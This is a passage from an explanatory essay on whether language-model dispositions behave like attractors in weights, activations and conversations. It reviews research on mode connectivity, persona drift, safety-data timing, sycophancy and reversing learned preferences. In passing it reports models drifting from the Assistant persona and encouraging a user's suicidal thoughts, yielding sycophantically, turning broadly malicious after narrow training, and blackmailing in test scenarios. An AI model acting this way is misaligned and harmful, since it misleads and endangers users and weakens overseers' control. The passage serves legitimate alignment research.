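Researchers apply the word "attractor" to a model's weights, to the character it displays and to the course of a conversation. Each moves on a different landscape, and a strong attractor in one need not mean a strong attractor in the others. Experimenters therefore have to decide which of the three they are trying to change before they look for a threshold.

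### Two landscapes in psychiatry

Psychiatrists faced a similar problem when they borrowed Waddington's picture. Astral Codex Ten's *The First Canal Paper* reviews a theory by Robin Carhart-Harris, Karl Friston and others that mental illness results from too much canalisation. Psychiatry at the Margins' *Reflections on Canalization and Psychopathology* quotes the passage that treats Waddington's valleys as "dynamical attractors", whose depth represents how strongly a habit or belief resists change. According to a summary in *Chronic pain as an emergent property of a complex system*, in an ill person such features "have come to dominate an individual's psychological state space".

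Deep CANAL, a follow-up by Juliani, Safron and Kanai, uses machine learning to separate two kinds of change. In inference, the ball moves over a fixed landscape, as when a person goes from one thought to the next. In learning, the landscape itself changes. *Neural Geometrodynamics, Complexity, and Plasticity* describes the same division as fast and slow brain dynamics. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a bad drug experience in which thoughts looped until the drug wore off and the landscape changed.

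Deep CANAL allows a mind to be too loose in one landscape and too rigid in the other. It describes attention deficit disorder and autism this way, because people with these conditions supposedly use their mental circuits inconsistently and also have trouble changing them. Astral Codex Ten objects that other researchers usually put autism at the opposite end of the inference scale, so the classification of illnesses is doubtful. The distinction between the landscapes still suits language models well, because a model's weights normally stay fixed while people talk to it, whereas people learn while they think.

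Training moves a language model's weights over a loss surface, and the final weights determine the landscape on which conversations move. An attractor on this second landscape can be strong and still be easy to move by further training. Suppose a conversation's tone is a number *x*, and each reply takes it halfway to a value *m* that depends on the weights. If a user disturbs the tone, only 3 per cent of the disturbance is left after five replies, so *m* is a strong attractor. But if new training data put the only low point of the loss at a different value of *m*, training moves *m* there with no barrier to cross, as with the single weight in the earlier example.

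| What moves | When it moves | What could pull it back | What would show a basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | In training | The slope of the loss, together with noise | Change the weights, resume the same training and see whether they return to the same region |
| The character, as a pattern of internal activity | While the model reads and writes | The fixed weights and the model's record of the text so far | Push the activity away, stop pushing and see whether it returns |
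| The conversation | From turn to turn | The replies of each participant | Disturb the conversation, remove the disturbance and see whether it returns |

### Measuring a barrier between two networks

For weights, the usual method compares two trained networks with the same design. An experimenter mixes their weights in varying proportions, which traces a straight line from one network to the other, and measures the error of each mixture. If *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the two lists of weights and *E* is the error, the height of the barrier is

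max *E*(α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂) − (*E*(*W*₁) + *E*(*W*₂))/2

where α runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are "linearly mode connected".

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used this method to find out when chance stops determining where a network ends up. They trained an image network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the images in a different random order and with different random distortions. They then tested 30 mixtures along the line between the two copies' weights and treated an error barrier of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier.

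When the copies separated at the very start, the error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing in all but the smallest network. When they separated later, the barrier shrank and then vanished. Measured on new pictures, it vanished once the copies separated after 3 per cent of training for ResNet-20 and 1.5 per cent for VGG-16, both trained on small photographs in ten classes. Two larger networks, trained on ImageNet, needed 20 per cent (ResNet-50) and 16 per cent (Inception-v3). On the training pictures, the copies had to separate later still for ResNet-50, and the barrier never vanished for Inception-v3 in the range that Frankle and colleagues tested.

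Copies that separate late also have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result. The team therefore repeated the experiment with the two smaller networks, training every pair of copies for a full run after the split, and found practically the same barriers.

### Ways around a barrier

A barrier can appear on the straight line between two networks even when no ridge separates them. For example, the loss (*w*₁² + *w*₂² − 1)² is zero everywhere on a circle. The line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) passes through the centre, where the loss is 1, but a model could go round the circle with the loss staying at zero.

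Real networks have many such detours. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of networks from different random weights. On the straight line between two VGG-16 networks, the error reached 90 per cent, which is chance level for ten classes. For two other designs it reached 80 and 66 per cent. They then used a program to bend the line at one point to lower the loss, and the error stayed nearly constant along it. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found similar paths with a method from chemistry that treats the path as a chain of points and moves each one downhill. They suggest that the low points of the loss are parts of "a single connected manifold" rather than the bottoms of separate valleys.

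Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of a network at one end of such a path with those of a network further along. Once the second network was 40 per cent of the way along, the combination was as accurate as one made from two separately trained networks, so the two were making different mistakes. A model's behaviour could therefore change considerably without its weights crossing a ridge in the loss.

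Ordinary training does not wander along these paths, even though they are level. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, attribute this to noise. Suppose that near the path the loss is *g*(*y*)*x*²/2, where *y* is the position along the path and *x* is the distance from it. The path is level because the loss is zero wherever *x* is zero. Random batches of examples keep pushing the weights off the path, into a strip whose width is proportional to 1/√*g*. Where *g* is four times as large, the strip is half as wide, and the weights spend about half as much time there. Noise therefore pushes the model towards places where the loss rises more gently on either side of the path.

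Di Carlo and colleagues found that the walls are steepest in the middle of the paths and gentlest near the ends. When they put an image network partway along a path and resumed training, it moved back to the nearest end, even where the loss rose slightly on the way. It moved faster with smaller batches or larger steps, both of which add noise. This nearly meets the test for a basin of weights, but the researchers had to confine the network to the path because it otherwise moved off in other directions. They also found that this pull separates copies for longer than loss barriers do, so two copies with no loss barrier between them may still end up confined to different parts of the same low region.

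In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how large a change to its weights a network can withstand. They changed the weights of one of two identical copies, then trained both on the same examples in the same order. Very early in training, changing a single weight was enough to leave a barrier between the finished copies. Later, it took a larger change. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. However, more pretraining made some language models less stable, which is another case where the valley does not simply get deeper as training goes on.

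### Why a barrier says little about dispositions

The moment when barriers vanish is machine learning's closest equivalent to a cell's time of commitment. After it, random differences in training no longer determine which region a network reaches. *Flat oceans* (2026) reports that the functions of networks forked from the same run also stay closer along the line between them, especially if the networks separated late, though it used small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that forking a run in this way has become a standard tool.

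Yet these experiments disturb training only mildly. Both copies continue with the same data and the same loss, so the test is more like jostling a cell in its normal surroundings than grafting it elsewhere. A new stage of training may also remove the old barriers.

Two networks can also behave identically despite a barrier between them. Suppose one network has a neuron that detects ears and another that detects wheels, and a second network has the same two neurons in the opposite order. The networks give the same answers, but averaging their weights produces two neurons that each respond to a mix of ears and wheels. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that separately trained networks usually need their neurons reordered before the loss stays low along a straight line between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports a conjecture by Ekdeep Lubana and colleagues that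 if no reordering removes the barrier, the networks must work by different mechanisms. If that is right, such a barrier would be evidence about how a model reaches its answers, which is closer to a disposition.

The absence of a barrier is even less informative, because error is averaged over all test examples. If one test example in 10,000 offered a chance to avoid being shut down, two models that always made opposite choices there would differ by only 0.01 percentage points in error. Frankle and colleagues allowed 2 percentage points for noise, which is 200 times as large. To find a barrier between dispositions, experimenters would have to measure the disposition itself along the line.

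### Character as a place in the model's activity

As a model reads and writes, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers. These numbers are the model's internal activity. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) averaged this activity to map the characters of three open models, with 27, 32 and 70 billion weights. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a beehive, and had it answer the same 240 questions in each role under five instructions. They also collected answers in which each model spoke as itself.

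Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among the roles, although the lists contain thousands of numbers. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters to ones that act like the usual helpful chatbot. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activity when a model speaks as itself minus the average when it plays a role. Any reply then has a position on that axis.

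Part of the axis exists before post-training. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activity of two models that had only been pretrained towards the Assistant end, the models described themselves as therapists or consultants more often and mentioned a religious purpose less often. This fits the proposal by Marks and colleagues that post-training selects a character from those the model learned in pretraining.

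To test whether models keep the Assistant persona, the team had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end while they helped with code or writing. They drifted away when the user confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one such conversation, a model eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

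The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where it was before. This looks like the landscape with one valley, where earlier positions have no lasting effect. But the evidence is indirect, because users react to earlier replies, so their latest message reflects some of the conversation's history.

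In one conversation, a model seems to return towards the Assistant. When a user told it to act as a broker of illegal stock tips, its activity moved far from the Assistant end. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, its activity moved back, and the model then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts. Lu and colleagues call this an "Assistant attractor". But requests for explanations pull a model towards the Assistant anyway, so the user was now pulling it in the opposite direction. There may be no neutral message equivalent to the embryologists' neutral dish.

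The same researchers conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. They strengthened the tether by raising activity along the axis to a minimum value whenever it fell below that value. In two of the models, this cut harmful answers to prompts that assign a dangerous role by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss on four tests of ability. But the minimum is a barrier added from outside, and the need for it suggests that the valley's own walls are low.

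### Whether characters have separate basins

A landscape of forks needs more than one favoured region. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue that models have several regions with natural boundaries, each corresponding to a stable character, or persona. A region is a basin to the extent that the model tends to end up there ("privileged") and resists leaving ("sticky").

They name three candidates and call the evidence partial. The first is the Assistant. The second is an "evil" character seen in emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it malicious in general. The third is "Aura", a character that says it is conscious and that some users believe they have awakened.

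The case for the evil basin draws on evidence about both landscapes. The basin is supposedly privileged because models trained on bad advice about quite different subjects, such as medicine and extreme sports, change in very similar directions. This finding is about how training changes the weights. The basin is supposedly sticky because a model that has turned evil during a conversation is hard to steer back, which is a finding about the model's activity while its weights are fixed. Either finding could be true without the other, since a character might be easy to train into a model and still disappear when a user next asks a polite question.

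Models leave the Assistant character only under pressure, which Beckmann and Butlin take as a sign that it is sticky. But a smooth slope with one favoured end would produce the same behaviour. Hysteresis would be better evidence of a boundary. To test for it, an experimenter could increase the pressure step by step until the character changed, then reduce it and see whether the old character returned only at a much lower pressure than the one at which it had changed.

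Beckmann and Butlin also distinguish personas from roles, which are shallower. An Assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model that has taken on the character more deeply does not. If they are right, researchers who ask a model to play 275 roles may learn mostly how the Assistant plays them, and less about which other characters could replace it.

Their own small experiment shows one way a character can last. A language model stores some of its internal activity for each earlier token and uses it when writing the next one. They took a conversation in which a model had become Aura and, without changing any words, shifted the stored activity for the model's own replies towards the Assistant. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a language model. On a wider set of questions,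 its score for Aura-like answers fell from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9.

So the model does keep a memory of its character beyond the text of the conversation. This memory need not come from a valley, since a record can also persist on flat ground. It lasts for only one conversation, so if Aura appears again in a new one, the cause must be the weights or the new user.

### Conversations between models

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors in debates between two models. Each debate lasted 20 turns, with one model arguing for a motion on one of 20 controversial topics and the other arguing against it. Some debates paired a model with a copy of itself, and others paired two different models. They converted each reply into 384 numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic, which left mainly differences in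 manner and argument.

When models debated their own copies, the conversations began close together and then separated into regions typical of each model. To measure the separation, Ko and Geiping divided the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of its own. They treat a score above 1 as a sign of a separate basin, and the models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But the score is equal to

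1 + *W*ᵦ/*W*ₐ + *D*²/*W*ₐ

where *W*ₐ and *W*ᵦ are the spreads of the two groups and *D* is the distance between their centres. Even if the centres coincide, the score is above 1, and with equal spreads it is 2. Most of the scores are therefore weak evidence by themselves.

The repeated runs are more convincing. Selected debates ended in similar regions with three different random seeds, and the models still differed from one another when neither participant had a side to defend. Each model seems to have a typical way of ending a long discussion with itself. Claude Haiku, for instance, tends to comment on the conversation it is having.

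When different models debated, each steadily pushing the other, their final replies were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than when each had debated itself. The change ranged from 68 per cent closer, for two small GPT models, to slightly further apart, for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved towards its partner's usual endpoint, with 0 for no movement and 1 for the whole way. GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest, at 0.665, and Claude Haiku least, at 0.266. Much of the movement was towards neither model's usual endpoint, so partners did not simply meet between the two.

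A system in a basin should resist a push and also return once the push ends. These debates couldn't test the return because the partner stayed throughout. A stricter test would replace the partner with a copy of the model after ten turns. If Claude Haiku's style has a single basin, the conversation should then drift back to its usual endpoint. If it stayed where the first partner had taken it, that would be evidence of memory, and varying the length of the push could then show whether there was also a threshold.

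The best-known conversational attractor is "spiritual bliss", a state that the AI company Anthropic described and named in 2025. Ko and Geiping recount that in more than 90 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies slightly more warmly than the other did. If each reply were 10 per cent warmer than the last, a bias too small to notice in one answer would increase warmth nearly sevenfold in 20 replies.

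An attractor like this can therefore depend on a very small tendency in the weights. Reducing the amplification from 10 per cent per reply to just below zero would make the warmth fade instead of grow. Whether a little training could do that depends on the loss surface, which can't be inferred from conversations held with fixed weights, even if they reliably end in the same place.

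## Whether the timing and order of training leave a lasting mark

In Waddington's picture, a cell reaches the later stages of development only through the earlier ones. If the same is true of language models, the timing of training material should matter as well as the amount. Two models trained on the same texts in different orders should acquire different dispositions, and the difference should persist through later training.

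### Safety data at different points in pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They added safety material at the start, after 20 per cent of pretraining, after 60 per cent, or never. Before the material was added, the models trained only on text that had passed a filter for harmful content. Afterwards, the training data also included altered versions of harmful passages. The researchers had rewritten some to explain why the behaviour is dangerous, turned the worst into requests followed by refusals, and inserted a warning tag throughout others.

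They tested the models straight after pretraining, again after instruction tuning that included some refusal training, and again after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which can weaken refusals even though the problems have nothing to do with safety. The models generated answers in two ways. Ordinary sampling draws each token at random from the ten most probable. SafeBeam keeps ten candidate continuations and drops the half that are most likely to continue with the warning tag.

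| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Against attack texts optimised for each model | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The entry for ordinary sampling after mathematics fine-tuning is less certain than it looks, because the paper gives the best starting point in three different ways. According to the abstract, a start at 20 to 60 per cent often works best, most clearly after fine-tuning. The best start is 0 or 20 per cent in the caption of the figure for the fine-tuned models and roughly 20 per cent in the discussion of results, so only 20 per cent is consistent with all three.

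A later start also means less safety material. It was in the mix for all 600 billion tokens when included from the beginning, 480 billion when introduced 20 per cent of the way through, and 240 billion when introduced at 60 per cent. Sam and colleagues reply that more material did not consistently make a model safer, so timing must matter too. That means more isn't always better, but quantity could still explain the results if an intermediate amount works best. Quantity alone might also explain the SafeBeam results, since the method relies on the model having learned which texts go with the warning tag. The error bands for ordinary sampling come from five rounds of sampled answers, so they don't show how much a second pretraining run would have differed.

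A critical period, like the one in image networks trained on blurred pictures, doesn't by itself predict that the best start would fall in the middle. Achille and colleagues blurred the pictures for a fixed length of training and varied when the blur began, so it could miss the sensitive window by coming too early or too late. Here the safety material stayed in the mix until the end of pretraining, so a model that had it from the start also had it during any later window. With only a critical period at work, starting at 0 per cent should be at least as good as starting at 20 per cent, and safety should fall only when the start came after the window had closed.

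Introducing safety material in the middle of training can be best only if introducing it earlier does some harm. Sam and colleagues suggest that the material may interfere with learning the basics of language, which would leave the model with shallow rules that later training easily removes. To test this, experimenters could give every model the same block of safety material, say 100 billion tokens, and change only when it appears in training.

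### Principles added just before post-training

Developers often train a model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts between the bulk of pretraining and post-training, a stage called midtraining. Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AI kept most of their benefit when a model was trained on them only at this stage, so if there is a sensitive period for such material, it had not ended by then.

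The University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* (September 2026) describes a later study led by Desiree Cho and involving two of the same researchers. The team midtrained models on texts based on Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, then tested them after midtraining, after SFT and after further fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. On several safety tests, the improvement over a control model lasted longer than one might expect if post-training simply overwrote it. The models were also less likely to blackmail in experimental scenarios. Some of the advantages faded when a model came under pressure or faced conflicting values. How the team structured the texts seemed to matter less than whether the model saw them at all.

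Unrelated fine-tuning resembles the embryologists' test of growing tissue in a neutral dish. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) comes closer to their grafting test, because some of its later training data conflicted with the midtraining. Small amounts of such data could override the motivation the model had learned. The effects of midtraining also carried over only inconsistently to behaviour that the researchers had not been able to demonstrate in the training examples. The study used mainly one fairly simple setting and few seeds, but its result fits the view that a disposition can survive unrelated training without being hard to change.

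Neither study shows that midtraining is a better time than any other. To show that, experimenters would have to train other copies of the model on the same principles earlier in pretraining or during SFT.

### A difference that appears only under further training

Order can also leave a mark that ordinary tests don't detect. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an OLMo-2 checkpoint with about a billion weights and 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source. Two got web text, and the other four each got one of mathematics, synthetic textbooks, writing about how AI should behave, or safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. All six then went through the same SFT, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same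 DPO.

After SFT, the copies scored within about one point of each other on refusals, following instructions and general ability, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer one. DPO then reduced their refusal rates by different amounts. The rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy last trained on ordinary web text and by 24.0 in the safety-text copy. On one set of unsafe requests, the drops were 51.9 and 35.7 points. The other four copies had little or no such protection. The researchers also tried replacing DPO with GRPO on a task unrelated to safety, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The two main copies learned the task equally well, but the safety-text copy kept far more of its refusals.

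The copies' response to a later influence depended on their earlier training, much as the response of the misplaced leg in Waddington's flies depended on its earlier development. This similarity is an inference. The copies differed from the flies in that their protection was a matter of degree, with no sign of a threshold, and came from the most recent part of pretraining.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro tested the second point directly. They trained two copies on both the safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. The protection appeared only when the safety text came last. It survived SFT, but another 500 million tokens of web text were apparently enough to remove it. Tests that train a model further on neutral data can therefore give different results depending on which neutral data the experimenters choose.

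The protection also nearly disappeared when the last batch of text was only a few hundredths of a per cent of the earlier training. If the protection depends on this share, a model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text, rather than 500 million, for a similar effect.

### Reported hysteresis in DPO

Hysteresis would be much better evidence of separate valleys than a lingering difference between two copies of a model. *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports hysteresis for β, a DPO setting that controls how far training moves a model from a frozen copy of itself. Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure on the model, although in the usual derivation a larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

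Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, either directly at β = 0.01 for 200 steps or by a detour of 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. He then compared the probabilities the model gave to right and wrong answers, with positive scores favouring the right ones. On three logic questions, the average score over five seeds was +0.29 after direct training and −0.12 after the detour. Resistance to false claims, which is closer to a disposition, was also lower after the detour (−1.71, compared with −0.75), but this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.109).

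For logic, a paired *t*-test gave *p* = 0.032, while a second test, which uses only the ranks and signs of the differences, gave 0.0625. That is the lowest value the second test can give with five seeds, because five differences all have the same sign by chance with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

A more serious weakness is that the detour had twice as many training steps. If logic scores simply fall as DPO goes on, the detour would end lower without any hysteresis, and Pollanen did not run 400 steps at 0.01 for comparison. Even that would not have been enough, as the landscape with only one valley shows:

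*dx*/*dt* = −*x* + *s*

Suppose that *x* starts at 0. After one unit of time at *s* = 1, it reaches 0.63. If it instead spends one unit at *s* = 2 and then one at *s* = 1, it ends at 1.10. Two units at *s* = 1 bring it to 0.86, so a gap remains even when the total time is the same. All three runs are still moving toward the single valley at 1, and they differ only because none has had time to settle.

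A proper test for hysteresis would raise β in small stages, let the model settle at each one, and then lower β through the same stages. If the model is just slow to respond, its scores on the way up and on the way down should get closer as the stages get longer. If there are two valleys, a gap should remain however long the stages are. Pollanen did not raise and then lower β, so the experiment shows path dependence over a few hundred steps but not whether there is hysteresis.

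### When flattery takes its final form

Researchers can also look for lasting marks by following one disposition through the training of many models. Huang and Cai (2026) did this in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* for sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion without new evidence. They measured it at 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 open models.

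Each trial begins with a short account of something a person did. In one, the narrator bakes cookies with peanuts instead of chocolate chips for a friend who is deathly allergic to nuts. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, testing both "wrong" and "acceptable". The user then states the opposite opinion, questions the verdict or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict.

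Capitulation is the probability that the model abandons the planted verdict under pressure, minus the probability that it does so after the neutral remark. At the end of OLMo-3 7B's first pretraining stage, the model abandoned the verdict 46 per cent of the time after the neutral remark and about 70 per cent of the time after a contrary opinion, so the subtraction reduced its capitulation score from about 0.70 to 0.24.

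Two models can have the same average and still give way on different questions. Huang and Cai therefore drew up an "item map" for each checkpoint, which records how much pressure changes its verdict on each of 240 accounts. To find out when a finished model's map took shape, they tried to predict it from earlier checkpoints. They began with how an earlier checkpoint behaved without pressure, then added that checkpoint's own map, and calculated

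*I* = 1 − (squared error with the map) / (squared error without it)

If adding the map cuts the error from 100 to 15, *I* is 0.85. If the map is no help, *I* is 0.

Capitulation usually appeared before post-training, but the timing varied between models. In OLMo-3 7B, the score jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the point in midtraining where the data began to include instructions. K2-Horizon 3.7B already capitulated at its first measured checkpoint, while Apertus v1 8B hardly did so until SFT, which raised its score from 0.10 to 0.27. Post-training raised the average score in some models and lowered it in others, with a median change of 0.11. These results show no sign of a single early period that determines whether a model becomes sycophantic.

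The item maps formed later, and a model's map at the end of pretraining typically predicted almost none of its final map, with a median *I* of 0.03 and a maximum of 0.31. On routes with SFT, the SFT checkpoint usually predicted part of the final map and the DPO checkpoint most of it. Tülu-3 8B is one of several assistants built on the same pretrained Llama model. Its own DPO checkpoint removed 85 per cent of the remaining error in predicting its final map, while the best of the other assistants removed only 19 per cent. Two of those others differ sharply on the peanut cookies. A contrary opinion raises Hermes-3's chance of abandoning the planted verdict from 12 to 94 per cent, but raises that of Meta's own assistant only from 49 to 60 per cent.

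A finished model's weak spots are easier to predict from its own previous training stage than from a sibling model. Huang and Cai identified the fifth of questions on which pressure had the most effect on Tülu-3 70B. A list drawn from the model's own DPO checkpoint was 90 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent for a list from a sibling model and about 20 per cent for questions picked at random.

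These results are hard to reconcile with a strong form of the view that early training commits a model, at least for the details of where it gives way under pressure. But *I* may understate pretraining's influence, because the calculation first removes whatever the model's behaviour without pressure can predict. That behaviour explained a median of 71 per cent of the variation for moral accounts and one form of disagreement.

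Five versions of OLMo-3 7B that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without SFT, also differed. The pretrained model predicted their maps with an *I* between 0.33 and 0.94. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning works with answers the model already gives, whereas SFT brings in answers from outside. But the recipes differ in data, length and method, so the comparison can't show which matters. A map's late formation also doesn't show that the map would be hard to change again.

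### How far chance alone can separate runs

The same base model can also produce different models when the fine-tuning procedure is identical. In the classic demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run began with the same pretrained weights, and only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small added output layer varied.

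On familiar kinds of sentences, every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and two runs gave the same answer 93.1 per cent of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on sentence pairs where the shortcut of matching words fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both use the same words. On such pairs, where guessing would score 50 per cent, the runs scored from 0 to 66.2 per cent. The training data had left open whether to attend to grammar or just to matching words, so chance in fine-tuning determined which each run did.

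Some evidence suggests that a ridge separates the two kinds of run. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the runs by whether low-loss paths connected their weights. Grouping the runs by how well they handled the misleading sentences gave essentially the same result. Barriers in the loss are often a poor guide to behaviour, but here they separated two ways of doing the task. All 100 runs shared their pretraining, so they diverged after it.

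*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) reports a far wider spread, though the post calls the work "mostly a toy project". Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, answered 2,400 questions, mostly about itself, and gave each answer a reward from 0 to 9 with no criteria. GRPO then trained it on those rewards for 600 steps. The 60 runs, 30 for each of two ways of asking for the reward, all started from the same weights and used the same questions in the same order. Within each group of 30, the runs could therefore differ only because of chance in the sampling.

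All 60 trained models ended up somewhat different. One wrote as a loyal party member, another professed love for the universe, and another produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. The original model always denied having feelings, while many of the trained models claimed to have them. Part of that change is an artefact, because many of the trained models tended to answer "Yes" to any question.

The original model already favoured 9 when it named a single number. GRPO compares rewards within a group, so small chance differences in the ratings may have had a large influence. The self-reinforcement seen in other GRPO training could then have amplified them.

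Sixty different outcomes could come from random drift on flat ground, so they are not evidence of sixty valleys. If there were valleys, separate runs should arrive at the same few characters. *What am I, if not an AI?* (May 2026), another forum post, describes something like that in two models trained with reinforcement learning to stop identifying as language models. The training didn't specify what they should be instead. Mistral 7B became a Catholic American woman in most runs. Llama 3.1 8B varied more, but its characters were mainly rural working-class Americans. The recurring character might be a valley, or just the most likely alternative in the original model. Experimenters could test which by pushing finished runs slightly away from the character, continuing the same training and seeing whether they return.

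### Copying, averaging and going back

Most of these experiments rely on sending the same ball down the hill more than once, which Waddington's picture does not allow. Biologists can partly do this, because a dividing cell makes a near copy of itself and laboratories can freeze early cells for later use. But no one can return a particular nerve cell to the exact state it had a week ago or average it with a skin cell.

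Commitment is easier to measure in a model than in an embryo because a model can be copied. An embryologist who grafts a tissue can't also leave that same tissue in place to see how it would have developed. Experimenters can save a model checkpoint every thousand steps, train a copy of each one directly against the disposition, and look for the first copy in which the disposition resists change. They can repeat this with several seeds to find out whether resistance appears suddenly or gradually.

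Copies of a model can also be averaged, weight by weight. In the double-well landscape, averaging models at 0.9 and 1.1 gives 1, the bottom of the valley they share, while averaging models at −1 and 1 gives 0, the top of the ridge between their valleys. Training would not have moved either of those last two models to the ridge without a strong push, but a slight tilt could send their average into either valley. In real networks, an average of models from different valleys may also perform badly at everything, as many halfway mixtures of image networks did.

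Going back to a saved checkpoint avoids the ridge, but the compute needed depends on how far back the fork was. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. Restarting one from the beginning of midtraining would take very roughly a tenth of that, since a tenth of the tokens remained. Undoing an early fork would mean repeating almost the whole run. The model also loses everything else it has learned since the checkpoint, unless the developers teach it again.

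Only people who have a model's earlier weights can undo a disposition by restoring them. Developers of open models often publish just some of their checkpoints, which is why Huang and Cai could not observe several transitions. A company may thus be able to undo a disposition in an afternoon, while someone who has downloaded only the finished model would have to train it away.

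## What it costs to reverse a learned disposition

The amount of training needed to remove a disposition is most informative when compared with the amount needed to instill it, but few experiments measure both. The most thorough one that does is about political opinions. A tendency to side with one party across many questions fits the definition of a disposition, though probably a shallower one than honesty or flattery.

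### Eleven models with different politics

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States answer differently. They reworded each of 100 questions in 25 ways to make 2,500 training examples. They then made eleven datasets, from wholly Republican to wholly Democratic in steps of 10 per cent, by changing only which party's answer counted as right. A model's agreement score is the share of Democratic answers among the questions on which it gives either party's answer, so 0 is wholly Republican and 0.5 is balanced.

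Liu and colleagues used SFT to train Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion weights and no post-training, on each of the eleven datasets. This produced eleven models with scores from 0.00 to 0.99. They then gave each model a second stage of SFT, DPO or GRPO on each of the eleven mixtures. The table shows the results for the models with the lowest and highest scores. The percentages are the share of Democratic answers in the second stage, and "balanced" means a score between 0.4 and 0.6.

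| Second stage | First stage | Ends Republican | Ends balanced | Ends Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | All Republican | 0–40% | 50% | 60–100% |
| SFT | All Democratic | 0–40% | 50% | 60–100% |
| DPO | All Republican | 0–60% | 70% | 80–100% |
| DPO | All Democratic | 0–30% | Never | 40–100% |
| GRPO | All Republican | 0–100% | Never | Never |
| GRPO | All Democratic | Never | 0–20% | 30–100% |

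A second round of SFT erased the preference instilled by the first. Each of the eleven models reached balance at some mixture between 40 and 60 per cent Democratic, and Liu and colleagues found the same with two other models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Reversing the preference took no more examples or passes through the data than instilling it, and no larger step size.

When 40 to 60 per cent of the preferred answers in DPO training were Democratic, each of the two extreme models stayed on the side where it began. This range looks like the one between the two thresholds in the double-well equation, where a cell's state depends on its past. GRPO was weaker still at reversing a model's leaning. The Republican model stayed Republican even when it was rewarded only for Democratic answers.

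The SFT results also show little sign of a ridge. The agreement score counts only a model's most probable answer, so a model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 on every question would score 1. This could make the switch between 40 and 60 per cent seem more abrupt than it was. Liu and colleagues also measured confidence on a scale from 0 (evenly spread probabilities) to 1 (certainty), and found that it averaged below 0.25 after SFT on balanced data. These models had settled near the middle on individual questions, which would be hard to do if a ridge separated two valleys.

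The preferences being reversed had also been learned very recently. Before any post-training, the models picked the first option listed at least 95 per cent of the time, so Liu and colleagues could not measure any political preferences the models had from pretraining. An older or more general disposition might be harder to reverse.

### Why DPO keeps so much of the old preference

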